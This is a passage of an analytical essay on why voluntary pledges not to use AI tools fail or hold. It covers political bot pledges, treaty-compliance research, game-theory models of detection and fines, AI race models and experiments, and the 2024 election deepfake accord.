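# Voluntary pledges not to use or release AI tools: why many fail and which have held

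## What a restraint pledge is and how to judge whether it held

A restraint pledge is a public promise not to use, sell or release something, even though doing so would be legal. Political parties make such promises about campaign methods, companies about their products and governments about weapons. They are common in artificial intelligence, where many uses have no law against them. Judging whether they work is harder than it seems, partly because a signatory can easily keep a promise that doesn't require it to give anything up.

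An early example concerns bots, programs that post on social media, often while posing as people. In *Let's Make Candidates Pledge Not to Use Bots*, a Reuters article from January 2014, Philip Howard, a communication scholar at the University of Washington, asked political leaders to pledge not to use bots. He listed attempts to sway elections with them in the United Kingdom, Mexico and South Korea, and reported that bots made up a fifth of the Twitter followers of Canada's leading politicians at the last election. *Presidential candidates should pledge not to fake out the voters* (2019), a Washington Post editorial, later gave the usual reason for turning to candidates, which is that the authorities can do little about misinformation from domestic sources, so the campaigns are the best hope.

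Howard's pledge would require candidates to give up a cheap tool that their opponents may keep using. It puts the duty on candidates, whom voters can hold responsible, but candidates often do not run the bots. Howard and Woolley (2016) report in *Bots Unite to Automate the Presidential Election* that Wellesley College researchers found a conservative group had used bots against Martha Coakley in the 2010 Senate race, which she lost to Scott Brown. In the 2012 Quebec election, an account named CAQBot tweeted 11,000 times for the party Coalition Avenir Québec. Fenwick McKelvey and Elizabeth Dubois, writing in *Policy Options* in 2017, say that a follower programmed it, not the party. Such candidates could sign Howard's pledge, keep it and still benefit from the bots.

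The word "bot" is also very broad. McKelvey and Dubois see little harm in a bot that openly relays a party's announcements, and Howard had earlier written a piece titled "Let's Build Pro-Democracy Twitter Bots". A pledge against all bots would rule out both kinds.

### Laws, treaties and promises to act

A law, unlike a pledge, binds people whether or not they agree to it. The California bot bill that Weaver (2018) discusses in *Everything Is Not Terminator*, for example, applied to "any person". Existing law may already cover part of what Howard wanted. Howard, Woolley and Calo (2018), in *Algorithms, bots, and political communication in the US 2016 election*, argue that political bots could break American rules on campaign coordination, solicitation and disclosure. Where those rules already forbid a use of bots, a candidate who promises to avoid it is only repeating a legal duty, so the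 restraint pledge covers only the uses that remain legal.

Treaties resemble pledges more closely. Simmons (2010), in *Treaty Compliance and Violation*, defines a treaty as a formal agreement between sovereign states, which creates legal obligations for those that ratify it. A government that merely announces a halt to nuclear tests takes on no such obligation. But the treaty record is useful evidence because most treaties, like pledges, lack a strong outside enforcer, and scholars have studied that record statistically. The claim that breaking a treaty has especially serious consequences rests, as Simmons points out, on people taking law more seriously than other commitments, so whoever makes a pledge probably risks less by breaking it.

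A promise to do something differs from a promise to refrain. McKelvey and Dubois want parties to disclose their bots, and Howard and Woolley, two years after Howard's original proposal, wanted candidates to vow to fight bots. Many actual pledges combine both kinds of promise. The "AI Pledge" that the columnist Geoffrey Fowler put to the 2024 US presidential candidates began with a promise to label AI-made communications, then listed three things not to do with AI, such as misrepresenting a competitor's words. The difference matters most for checking, because anyone can see a label, but an outsider has to infer abstention from a lack of evidence to the contrary.

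### Who promises, and to whom

Howard's proposal could have taken three forms. In the first, a single candidate would swear off bots regardless of what opponents did. The AI company Anthropic made this kind of pledge when it promised to pause under certain conditions. A pledge like this needs nobody else's consent, but whoever makes it bears the whole competitive loss.

Two rivals could instead pledge restraint to each other, as Scott Brown and Elizabeth Warren did over outside groups' advertising in the 2012 Massachusetts Senate race. If one side cheats, the other can respond by abandoning its own restraint.

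Many actors can also sign a joint text, as technology companies did in 2024 over election deepfakes. Deepfakes are AI-made or AI-altered recordings that show real people saying or doing things they did not. A joint text can bind most of a field at once, but it has to be worded so that even reluctant actors will sign, and with many signatories it is less clear who should respond when one of them breaks the pledge.

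### Five outcomes

Any pledge can end in one of five ways. Two of the examples below are treaties, taken from *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* by the political scientists Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996).

- Kept: the signatory holds back in substance as well as in form. Brown and Warren agreed to pay a penalty when outside groups advertised for them, and those groups largely stayed off the air.
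- Kept in letter only: the signatory obeys the words and defeats their purpose. The first SALT agreement of 1972 froze the number of American and Soviet launchers for intercontinental missiles, while both sides went on improving the weapons.
- Rewritten or withdrawn: the signatory changes or cancels the text. Anthropic dropped its pause promise in February 2026.
- Breached: the text stands and the signatory does what it forbids. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s, which limited warships, Japan's cruiser *Atago* exceeded its announced size by 20 percent.
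- Expired: the promise reaches its end date and nobody renews it. President Eisenhower let the American moratorium on nuclear tests lapse at the end of 1959, though the United States did not test again until 1961.

Defection means doing what the pledge ruled out, whether the pledge is still in force or has already been rewritten. A company that deletes a promise but never does what it ruled out has withdrawn its pledge without defecting. "Kept in letter only" is the most open to dispute of the five categories, because it requires a judgement about what the pledge was for.

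### What pushes on a signatory

Observability is how likely outsiders are to detect a breach, and how quickly. It is poor for bots. In *Bad News Bots*, Sam Woolley and Howard list giveaways such as accounts without a profile picture, replies within a second of a post, and the same wording from several accounts, but they add that well-designed bots use slang and common misspellings to blend in. Finding a bot also does not reveal who paid for it. Howard thought it unclear whether Mitt Romney's campaign had inflated his Twitter following or outsiders had done it to embarrass him, while Miles O'Brien reported on PBS that Romney "got caught buying bots" after gaining more than 140,000 followers in two days. If observers disagree about a case this conspicuous, a bot pledge would be very hard to police.

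Competitive pressure is the disadvantage a signatory faces by holding back when rivals do not. It depends heavily on coverage, the share of relevant rivals that the pledge binds. When Nover reported on Fowler's pledge in *I pledge allegiance against AI*, no candidate had taken it. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, endorsed it but wanted legislation because he predicted that candidates who refused would drag down the rest. Since only relevant rivals count toward coverage, a single refusal in a two-person race halves it, while a hundred signatures from people who were never going to buy bots add almost nothing.

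Enforcement is any penalty that follows a detected breach. A court can impose it, but so can voters, customers or a rival who retaliates. Simmons describes the usual account of agreements with no outside enforcer, in which each party complies only while it gains more from continuing than from abandoning the deal. Compliance then depends mostly on reciprocity and reputation, and reputation is a weak incentive where others cannot easily observe behaviour. Low observability therefore hides breaches and also weakens the penalty for them.

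### Why a kept pledge may prove little

Compliance alone does not show that a pledge restrained anyone. If every candidate in a race signs Howard's pledge and nobody finds a bot, the pledge may have restrained them, or they may never have wanted to use bots. This is the selection problem, which arises because signers differ from non-signers and choose what they sign.

Downs and colleagues were arguing against what they call the managerial school, scholars who had found that states generally obey their treaties with very little enforcement. On the managerial view, most violations come from ambiguous wording, limited capacity or social and economic change, and the remedies are transparency, technical help and better ways of settling disputes. Downs and colleagues accepted that compliance was high but objected to what the school inferred from it.

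Their analogy is a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has harmed her district's orchestras. She counts mistakes at fifteen concerts in her district and fifteen in a district that made no cuts, finds few in either, and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. But an orchestra with less rehearsal time picks easier pieces. States likewise choose which treaties to join, and they rarely spend years negotiating an agreement they expect to violate. A count of violations is therefore informative only if one also knows how much the treaty demanded.

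For treaties, the equivalent of difficulty is what Downs and colleagues call depth of cooperation, which is how far a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Since nobody can directly observe what states would have done, Downs and colleagues suggest estimating it from conditions at signing or by projecting the earlier trend.

They then argue that deeper agreements need stronger enforcement, using a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side gains by cheating whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual restraint to mutual cheating. In their example two states would each charge tariffs of 100 percent without a treaty, and consider equal cuts. Larger cuts make the treaty more valuable, but the temptation to cheat rises faster. Let $b$ be what the treaty is worth to a state in each period, $g$ the one-time gain from cheating, and $\delta$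 the weight a state gives to the next period relative to the present one. If cheating brings $T$ periods without the treaty, restraint pays only when

$$g \le b\,(\delta + \delta^2 + \dots + \delta^T).$$

With $\delta = 0.95$, as in the example, the cheat loses about $1.85b$ from two periods of punishment and $19b$ from endless punishment. Two periods are enough to support a 5 percent tariff cut, but even endless punishment cannot support a cut above 37.19 percent. The exact figures come from assumed payoffs and mean little outside the example, but the reasoning applies elsewhere. Good compliance with a 5 percent cut is no evidence that a 40 percent cut would survive.

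The historical evidence in the paper is mixed, though on balance it favours Downs and colleagues. The second SALT agreement let the total number of nuclear weapons grow by 50 to 70 percent. Most of the cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals came before states ratified the Montreal Protocol. When trade rules became more demanding in the 1990s, governments also made it much easier to retaliate against violators. The arms treaties from the end of the Cold War fit the argument less well. One of them cut strategic warheads by 40 percent with little provision for enforcement. Downs and colleagues concede that there is "no easy answer" to these cases, but doubt that the treaties were as deep as they look, because the Soviet system used as the baseline was disappearing. They may be right, but a critic who is free to change the baseline afterwards could make almost any treaty look shallow.

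Oil tankers show how hard it is to isolate the effect of enforcement. From 1954 to 1978, an international regime limited the oil that ships could discharge at sea, but discharges ran at three to thirty times the legal limit. Regulators then required tankers to have separate ballast tanks, and compliance became almost perfect. The managerial school counted this as a success for its approach. Downs and colleagues point out that ports could now detain ships that lacked the right certificate, which cost the operator about $20,000 a day. But a missing tank is also far easier to spot than a discharge in mid-ocean. Because violations became easier to detect at the same time as enforcement improved, the case doesn't show how much each contributed.

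### Screening and constraining

Statistical studies of a single commitment tested the selection problem more directly. States that accept Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding treaty promise not to restrict payments for ordinary international transactions. Simmons (2000) found that signatories were up to 27 percentage points less likely to impose such restrictions. *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (von Stein 2005) found that, among states that would eventually sign, the share with restrictions fell from 70 to 31 percent in roughly the four years before signature. The Fund usually urged countries to sign once they had removed their restrictions, so comparing signatories with other states mixes the effect of signing with differences that existed beforehand. After adjusting for unmeasured motives, von Stein concluded that the commitment itself did little to constrain states.

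In the main reply, *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005), Simmons and Hopkins argue that a treaty can both screen governments and constrain them. A government that expects consequences for breaking its word will sign only if it thinks it can comply. Once it has signed, it will try harder than others to comply when an unforeseen crisis makes restrictions tempting. Even governments' good behaviour before signing may be an effect of the treaty, if they are preparing to join.

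They also disputed the statistics, showing that much of the gap between the two estimates came from modelling choices unrelated to selection, such as how to account for the time since a country's last restriction. They then matched signatories with non-signatories that had the same record of restrictions over the previous four years and were similar in most other measured respects. In the year after signing, signatories were 24.2 percentage points less likely to restrict (95 percent confidence interval 3.9 to 43.1).

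Simmons and Hopkins's theoretical point seems right, and it is compatible with most of what Downs and colleagues say. Their estimate is less certain, because the interval is wide, they found matches for only 42 to 47 of 66 signatories, and matching cannot remove unmeasured differences. The Fund also rarely let a country sign while it still had restrictions, so part of the drop may reflect that entry requirement. Even the smallest estimates they accept are substantial, though. By those estimates, a country that had restricted payments a year earlier had a 24 percent chance of doing so again if it had not signed, and an 11 percent chance if it had.

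According to Simmons's later review, the difficulty of making a commitment screens out insincere parties, and the consequences of violating it constrain the rest. Pledges are likely to do worse than treaties in both respects. Announcing a pledge takes only a press release, while ratifying a treaty usually takes a legislative majority, so pledging screens out hardly anyone. Whether a pledge holds therefore depends mostly on the consequences of breaking it.

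The practical test is whether the signatory gave up something it wanted. Part of the evidence is whether it had been using or selling the tool before the pledge, or was clearly about to. The rest is whether it later passed up a chance to gain by breaking the pledge. Similar actors who never signed help to show what would have happened without it. For Howard's pledge, the informative case would be a candidate who had bought followers in the last race, was trailing in this one against an opponent with bots, and still bought none. A candidate with no online operation could keep the same promise, but that would be almost no evidence of restraint.

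The test also affects how to interpret failures. Downs and colleagues expect selection to distort the set of violations less than the set of treaties, because states are more likely to violate agreements they have a real temptation to cheat on. A deliberate breach at least shows that keeping the promise required something. Comparing how many pledges survive can therefore mislead, because the group with the best record may be the one that promised least.

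## When keeping a pledge pays and when breaking it does

In their tariff example, Downs and colleagues weighed what a state gains now by cheating against what it loses later, but they assumed that the other state always notices. For pledges about bots, the calculation must also account for breaches that nobody sees and rivals who will not face each other for long.

### The prisoner's dilemma, once and repeated

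Suppose two candidates have promised not to use bots. Each can hold back or defect, and each one's payoff depends on both choices. The letters below are the standard ones, so $T$ is now a payoff, not a number of punishment periods. The numbers are arbitrary.

- $T = 5$ for defecting while the other holds back
- $R = 3$ for each if both hold back
- $P = 1$ for each if both defect
- $S = 0$ for holding back while the other defects

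Any game with $T > R > P > S$ is a prisoner's dilemma. Here a candidate who defects earns 5 instead of 3 if the opponent holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if the opponent also defects. If the candidates meet only once, both defect and get 1 each, though each would have got 3 if both had held back. Signing a pledge doesn't change these payoffs, so in theory it shouldn't affect what two purely self-interested candidates do.

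Repetition can make a difference because a rival can respond to cheating. Let $d$ be the discount factor, the weight on the next round that was $\delta$ in the tariff example. Suppose each side holds back until it sees a breach and then defects for good, a strategy known as the grim trigger. If a breach always comes to light after one round, keeping the pledge is worth $R/(1-d)$ in total, while breaking it brings $T$ once and $P$ in every later round. Keeping it pays when

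$$\frac{R}{1-d} \ge T + \frac{dP}{1-d}, \qquad \text{which simplifies to} \qquad d \ge \frac{T-R}{T-P}.$$

With the numbers above, $d$ must be at least 0.5. A signatory that gives the next round less than half the weight of the present one will cheat even if it is certain to be caught.

$d$ depends on the chance that the rivalry continues as well as on patience. The rivalry might end after any round, because a candidate retires or a company goes bankrupt, so the weight a signatory gives the next round has to be multiplied by the chance of reaching it. A signatory that weights the next round at 0.95 but sees only an 80 percent chance of reaching it has a $d$ of 0.76. Slow detection also makes a pledge harder to sustain. If a breach takes $L$ rounds to come to light, the condition becomes $d^L \ge (T-R)/(T-P)$. At $d = 0.9$ the pledge holds with a delay of six rounds but not seven, and at $d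 = 0.6$ it fails with a delay of two.

### When nobody may notice

Now suppose that a rival sees a breach with probability $q$ in each round, and that both sides defect for good once it does. A single breach gains $T-R$ immediately. With probability $q$ it also costs the cheat $R-P$ in every later round, which is worth $d(R-P)/(1-d)$ today. Keeping the pledge therefore pays when

$$q \ge \frac{(1-d)(T-R)}{d(R-P)}.$$

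It is enough to check whether a signatory gains from a single breach, because one who cheats undetected faces the same choice in the next round. With $T=5$, $R=3$ and $P=1$, a patient signatory ($d=0.9$) will keep the pledge if it expects its rival to catch at least about one breach in nine ($q \approx 0.11$), while an impatient one ($d=0.6$) must expect its rival to catch about two in three ($q \approx 0.67$). When a tool is hard to trace, the same monitoring could therefore be enough to deter a party that expects to fight elections for decades but not a candidate on a last campaign.

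The formula depends on the victim being unable to tell from its own results that someone cheated. That seems realistic for elections, since a losing candidate can rarely tell whether bots caused the loss.

False alarms make things worse. Outsiders can buy bots in a candidate's name, which is one explanation of Mitt Romney's sudden gain in followers. Let $f$ be the chance per round that the deal collapses although both sides have kept it. The future that a cheat puts at risk is then less valuable, and honesty offers less protection. The condition becomes

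$$q \ge f + \frac{(T-R)\,(1-d(1-f))}{d(R-P)}.$$

At $d=0.9$, a false-alarm rate of 5 percent raises the required $q$ from 0.11 to 0.21. A rival that responds to every suspicion can therefore make a pledge fail about as easily as a rival that never checks for violations.

### What a fine adds

Suppose a cheat also pays a fine $F$ when caught. $F$ could be money, lost votes or lost customers, as long as it comes on top of the rival's retaliation. The required detection rate falls to

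$$q \ge \frac{(1-d)(T-R)}{d\,[(R-P)+(1-d)F]}.$$

| Discount factor $d$ | $q$ needed with no fine | with $F=5$ | with $F=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.29 |
| 0.4 | impossible | 0.60 | 0.38 |

A fine thus partly makes up for breaches being hard to detect, and it helps most where the signatory is impatient. At $d=0.6$, a fine of 5 halves the detection rate needed. At $d=0.9$ it hardly matters, because the loss of future cooperation already provides most of the deterrence. At $d=0.4$ no amount of monitoring can sustain the pledge without a fine. But the effect of $F$ always depends on $q$, so even a huge fine does nothing if nobody can detect the breach.

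Fines can also rise with each violation. *From Firms to Computation* (2025) gives an example based on the original prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs in years of jail. Defecting saves a player one year whatever the other does, but each defection adds a penalty that grows with the player's record. At 0.4 years per recorded violation, the third penalty, 1.2 years, would be the first to exceed the year saved. The paper describes the result as a coordination game, in which each player wants to match the other. With these payoffs the effect is stronger, because a penalty of more than a year makes cooperation the best choice even against a defector.

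### The last round

None of this works if both candidates know which round will be their last. Suppose they will compete for exactly ten weeks and never again. In week ten there is no future cooperation to lose, so both break the pledge. Both can foresee this in week nine, so keeping the pledge then cannot secure cooperation in week ten, and they break it in week nine too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier week, back to the first, however patient the candidates are and however easily they can spot a breach.

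Election day is a known final round for a candidate, but much less so for a party, which will face the same opponent again. Governments that stop testing nuclear weapons have no fixed final round. An uncertain end is much less damaging than a known one, because it only lowers $d$.

The argument is probably too strong as a description of behaviour. It assumes each side is sure the other will reason all the way back, and even a little doubt can make it worthwhile to cooperate until near the end. But it suggests that breaches will cluster late in a campaign, when a scandal may also break too late to affect the vote. A penalty that falls due after election day can still deter a breach in the last round. If the rival keeps the pledge, a candidate will too as long as $qF \ge T-R$. With a fine of 10, that requires at least a 20 percent chance of being caught.

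### The assurance game

Some signatories would rather hold back as long as their rivals do. For them, the two highest payoffs switch places, so that $R=5$ and $T=3$, while $P=1$ and $S=0$ stay the same. This is an assurance game. Each signatory does best by doing what its rival does, so mutual restraint and mutual defection are both stable.

Whether restraint pays depends on how confident each side is that the other will hold back. If $x$ is the probability that the rival holds back, restraint pays when $5x \ge 3x + (1-x)$, so $x$ must be at least one third. The requirement is much stricter with more rivals. If there are five who decide independently, and a single defector is enough to spoil the benefit, each must hold back with a probability of about 0.80.

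A pledge needs penalties to work in a prisoner's dilemma, but in an assurance game it can work by changing what each side expects the other to do. A conditional pledge ("we will hold back if you do") also suits an assurance game much better, because the signatory wants to carry it out once the condition is met. Even so, the promise is imperfect evidence of intent. Someone who plans to defect still has a reason to make it, because they get 3 if the rival holds back and only 1 otherwise.

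The two games differ in whether a signatory would still want to break the pledge if it were certain that everyone else would keep it. A signatory to a pledge against election bots probably would. For an AI developer that fears its own product could cause a disaster, the answer may depend on how large the risk is.

### Models of an AI race

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, modelled that dependence on risk. Two developers race to complete a fixed number of steps. In each round they can take safety precautions, which costs money, or skip them and move $s$ times as fast. The first to finish wins a large prize, but a developer that skipped precautions may suffer a disaster and lose everything. The probability of disaster is $p$ for a developer that always skips them and proportionally lower for one that sometimes does. The researchers calculated how behaviour spreads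 in a population of 100 developers who tend to copy whoever earns more.

In a short race the prize outweighs everything else. Two unsafe developers finish $s$ times faster than two safe ones but keep their winnings only with probability $1-p$, so both do better by being safe when $p > 1 - 1/s$. Developers who copy more successful rivals tend towards safety only when $p > 1 - 1/(3s)$. The 3 appears because an unsafe developer wins the whole prize against a safe rival and half against an unsafe one, while a safe developer wins half against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one, so the unsafe developer's total is three times as large before speed and risk are counted.

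With $s=1.5$ these thresholds are 0.33 and 0.78. Han and colleagues call the range between them the dilemma zone, where developers would be better off if all were safe but the population drifts towards recklessness. The payoffs imply that this zone contains both of the games above. Up to a risk of about 0.67, a developer does better by racing even if its rival is safe, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. From there to 0.78 it is an assurance game, but the population still ends up racing because racing has the higher expected payoff for a player who doesn't know what the rival will do.

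In a long race, earnings along the way matter more than the final prize, and safe strategies do much better. The chance of being found out then has a large effect, because an unsafe developer who is caught loses that round's earnings. It has little effect in a short race, where one round's earnings are tiny compared with the prize. Adding competitors to a short race makes it more likely that at least one will develop unsafely, which enlarges the dilemma zone until the zone where safety wins on its own disappears.

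### Who commits, who stays out and who punishes

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021), a follow-up, added pledges. Before the race, the two developers can agree to be safe, and the agreement takes effect only if both accept. If one breaks it, either the other developer or an outside institution slows it down as punishment. A developer that punishes the other may also lose some speed. Developers who never agreed can race without punishment.

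Which strategy does best depends on the risk:

- At low risk, most players stay out and race openly.
- At intermediate risk, the most successful players commit, behave safely towards others who commit, and punish those who cheat. If the other side refuses to commit, they race too.
- At high risk, most players are safe without committing, since the danger is deterrent enough.

False committers, who sign the pledge and then race anyway, appear when punishing a cheat slows the punisher as much as the cheat. They largely disappear when punishing barely slows the punisher. At intermediate risk, the successful strategy is a conditional pledge backed by punishment. Developers who refuse to sign aren't punished, but they also don't get a safe rival to exploit.

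Han and colleagues compared this with sanctions on all unsafe behaviour, whether or not the developer had made a pledge. Voluntary commitments did better in two situations. When risk was low, blanket sanctions suppressed fast development that was better for the developers, while voluntary commitments preserved it by letting developers choose not to commit. In the lower part of the dilemma zone, commitments led to less unsafe behaviour than blanket sanctions under most assumptions about how efficient punishment was. Near the top of that zone and beyond it, safe behaviour dominated under both approaches. The results were similar when an institution did the punishing.

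The model supports voluntary pledges less broadly than the paper's title suggests. Developers choose whether to sign, but the agreement then binds them, the other side always sees a breach, and punishment slows the violator's development. That is a much stronger commitment than a pledge in a press release. The regulation used for comparison is also unusually blunt, since it punishes unsafe development even where the risk is trivial. Han and colleagues reply that regulators often cannot know the risk in advance, which is a fair point early in a technology's life. But the model measures welfare by the developers' own payoffs, so some racing that counts as beneficial in the model would not be if a disaster also hurt the public.

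Related models suggest ways to lower the cost of running such agreements. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (Han, 2022) reports that players who propose an agreement can drive out false committers by demanding high enough compensation for a breach, and do best when the two sides share the cost of arranging it. When checking on a partner is costly, players can also benefit from checking every round at first and only occasionally once the partner has proved reliable. Checking less often lowers $q$, so this approach suits partners with a lot of future business to lose.

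### People in a simulated AI race

Assuming that players copy the highest earner is convenient, but people may behave differently. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, July 2026) reports an experiment that put online participants in a similar race. The main analysis covers 338 people and 2,888 decisions.

Participants played in pairs, each as a company, and chose Safe or Unsafe in every round. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last, so players could not stop cooperating in anticipation of a known final round. The player ahead at the end won 100 units, or 50 in a tie. But a winner who had played Unsafe could suffer a setback and lose everything, with a probability equal to the share of Unsafe choices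 times a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent. The loser's earnings were never at risk.

Within a single round, Unsafe earned 2.4 against a Safe rival ($T$) and 2 against an Unsafe one ($P$), while Safe earned 1 against a Safe rival ($R$) and 0.6 against an Unsafe one ($S$). Both players earn more when both are Unsafe than when both are Safe, so the round is not a prisoner's dilemma, where mutual restraint would benefit both. Only the setback at the end of the race makes safety worthwhile. The table gives expected earnings over a whole race, which lasts nine rounds on average, for players who always make the same choice. The 30 percent row was not part of the experiment.

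| Maximum risk | Unsafe against Safe ($T$) | both Safe ($R$) | both Unsafe ($P$) | Safe against Unsafe ($S$) | Resulting game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 109.4 | 59 | 61.2 | 5.4 | mutual racing pays more |
| 30% | 85.1 | 59 | 47.6 | 5.4 | prisoner's dilemma |
| 60% | 48.6 | 59 | 27.2 | 5.4 | assurance game |
| 90% | 12.2 | 59 | 6.8 | 5.4 | assurance game |

Once the maximum risk passes about 13 percent, everyone does better if all act safely than if all race. If the only options are always racing and always being safe, both are stable when the maximum risk is between 51.5 and 92.1 percent.

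When the winner takes everything, a small breach can be profitable even though wholesale cheating would not be. Against a rival who is always Safe, a player can choose Unsafe once, finish half a step ahead and take the whole prize. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90 percent, that single choice carries a 10 percent risk of a setback and earns about 99 on average instead of 59. Monitoring that catches only flagrant violations would miss these small, profitable breaches.

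The participants chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time at a maximum risk of 10 percent, and 56 percent of the time at both 60 and 90 percent. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted in advance that participants would choose Unsafe less often at 90 percent than at 60, and that their attitudes to risk in a separate gambling task would predict their choices. Neither prediction held. Participants chose Unsafe significantly more often at 10 percent than at the other two levels, but the researchers added the 10 percent condition after seeing the early data.

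The remaining findings are exploratory. Participants were more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had just done so, which fits the idea that recklessness spreads by retaliation. In the fullest models, a player who had just played Safe and was in an average position had nearly twice the odds of choosing Unsafe if the opponent had just played Unsafe rather than Safe. But in the type of analysis the researchers had planned in advance, which allows each pair its own baseline, the estimate was less than half as large and narrowly missed significance ($p = 0.057$).

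The experiment is stronger evidence that people respond to what a rival does than that falling behind makes them reckless, which is the headline claim. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, those further behind were more likely to switch to Unsafe, but the result is barely significant in one model ($p = 0.048$) and not significant in another ($p = 0.113$). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimated effect is in the opposite direction. Every participant also had a rival and the same prize to win, so the experiment cannot show how much competition itself contributed.

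### Promises with and without sanctions

None of those participants could talk to each other or promise anything. *Covenants with and without a Sword* (Ostrom, Walker and Gardner, 1992) tested promises directly by comparing groups that could communicate, groups that could fine each other, and groups that could do both. The title alludes to Hobbes's view that agreements are only words unless someone can enforce them.

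*Coping with Tragedies of the Commons* (Ostrom, 1998) reports results from this line of experiments, in which group members repeatedly divided tokens between a safe investment and a shared resource whose returns fell if the group put in too much. Holding back was good for the group, but each member gained by putting more into the resource. Standard theory predicts the same overuse whether or not people can talk, since nobody enforces what they say. It also predicts that nobody will pay to fine someone else.

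| What the group could do | Tokens per person | Share of maximum earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Neither talk nor fine | 10 | 37% |
| Neither talk nor fine | 25 | −3% |
| Talk before every round | 10 | close to 100% |
| Talk before every round | 25 | 62% |
| Fine each other, without talking | 25 | 39%, with the gain wiped out by fines and fees |
| Talk once, then fine | 25 | 85%, or 69% after fines and fees |
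| Agree on a plan and choose their own fines | 25 | 93% |

Talk alone worked well in the 10-token groups, where members exceeded the agreed investment on only 19 of 368 occasions, or 5 percent. Members saw only the group's total, so they could tell that someone had cheated but not who. Scolding the unknown culprit in the next discussion was often enough to restore compliance. With 25 tokens each, members could gain more by cheating, and the breach rate rose to 13 percent. Downs and colleagues would expect this pattern, in which promises become less reliable as they ask for more.

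Fines without discussion achieved little. People paid to punish others much more often than theory predicts, but some of the fines were revenge by members who had been fined. Results were best when groups wrote their own rules. Four of the six groups did so, and their breach rate was 4 percent, compared with 42 percent in the other two. Because the groups chose for themselves, some of that gap may exist because cooperative groups were more willing to adopt fines.

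*Synergistic effects of voting and enforcement on internalized motivation to cooperate* reports an experiment by DeCaro, Janssen and Lee with 40 groups. Cooperation was strongest in groups that could both vote on their rules and enforce them, and it continued after the researchers removed enforcement. It was weakest in groups that could enforce rules the researchers had imposed. Because the researchers decided which groups could vote, selection is less likely to explain the whole advantage of self-chosen rules.

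There is less agreement on whether fines add anything once people can talk. In *Swords without covenants do not lead to self-governance*, which also used a shared resource, agreements increased cooperation, but fines between members did not, with or without an agreement. *Communication trumps penalties in new study of social-ecological systems* (2010), a report on later work by Ostrom and others, also describes communication as more effective than penalties. Fines alone seem to be a poor substitute for an agreement, and promises seem able to restrain people more than the simple model predicts.

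Ostrom also notes that participants never used the grim trigger. They scolded, fined and often forgave. The formulas above rely on the harshest retaliation available. With milder retaliation, someone who breaks the pledge has less future benefit to lose, so deterrence requires a higher $q$ or a larger fine. But milder retaliation also does less damage after a false alarm.

### What the models and games leave out

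Real pledges probably work less well than those in the laboratory. Participants made their promises face to face, in small groups and with little money at stake, and the fines ranged from ten cents to a dollar. A company's board does not meet its rivals before every decision, and the executive who made a promise may have left by the time keeping it costs the company money. An organisation may also fail to control everyone who acts on its behalf, as happened with the follower who programmed CAQBot.

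The payoffs in the models also stay fixed, while real tools improve. Suppose bots become more persuasive and $T$ rises from 5 to 7. At $d=0.9$ the detection rate needed doubles to 0.22, and at $d=0.6$ no detection rate is high enough. So even a pledge that everyone signed sincerely can be easy to keep at first and no longer worth keeping a few years later. A real signatory may then rewrite the pledge, which none of these games allows.

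Retaliation works only if the rival was holding back. A signatory that makes a unilateral pledge while its rivals carry on gets $S$ in every round, and the rivals have no restraint to withdraw if it cheats. Only penalties from others, such as customers or voters, or the signatory's own convictions can then make it keep the pledge. The payoffs used here don't include convictions, though one could add them by lowering $T$ for a signatory that would be ashamed to cheat.

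Finally, what counts as a breach is clear in these games, because each choice is either Safe or Unsafe and a token is either in the shared resource or not. But two campaigns that have sworn off "deceptive" bots can sincerely disagree about whether an account that posts slogans all night counts. Such a dispute can let a real breach pass or set off retaliation against someone who kept the promise, so loose wording both lowers $q$ and raises $f$.

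## Vague wording: the election deepfake accord and the White House commitments

Two well-known AI pledges are very hard to break, mainly because their wording is vague. In the AI Elections Accord of February 2024, technology companies promised to act against deepfakes in that year's elections. In 2023, AI companies promised the White House that they would test their models, secure them and tell the public about them. Outsiders who later tried to work out whether the companies had kept these promises had little to check against.

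The election deepfake accord and the White House commitments are mostly promises to act rather than pure restraint pledges, but the difference is small. A company that promises to test every major model before release is also promising not to release untested ones, and a vague term like "reasonable precautions" is equally hard to check in either kind of promise.

### What makes a breach provable

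A social media company could promise, "Until the end of 2026, we will label every election deepfake within 48 hours of a user report, and each month we will publish how many we labelled late." If it then left a reported deepfake unlabelled for three days, it would have broken its promise, and everyone would know which company was responsible.

Small changes to the text would remove that certainty. If the company promised to "take reasonable precautions" instead of to label, the same video would not prove a breach, because the company could say its precautions had failed. If the promise came from "the industry", the site hosting the video and the firm whose software made it could blame each other. Without the 48-hour deadline, the company could always say it was still working on the problem. Without the monthly figures, outsiders would have to find the late labels themselves. The end date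 matters too, because from January 2027 the company could ignore every report without breaking its promise.

Breaches are harder to detect when a pledge doesn't require signatories to report. A vague verb is a worse problem, because even when everyone can see a deepfake video, nobody can say that it breaches the pledge.

### Who signed the accord

Executives from eight companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok, announced the accord on February 16, 2024 at the Munich Security Conference. *Tech giants sign voluntary accord to combat election deepfakes generated with AI* (O'Brien and Swenson, 2024) reports that twelve other companies joined them. One was the social media platform X, which surprised observers because its owner, Elon Musk, had sharply cut its moderation teams. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, did not sign.

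The Munich Security Conference now lists 27 signatories, including seven that joined later. At least one of these, Zefr, seems to have joined very late. Its press release on the accord (2024) dates from October, less than three months before the promised steps were due to end.

### The accord clause by clause

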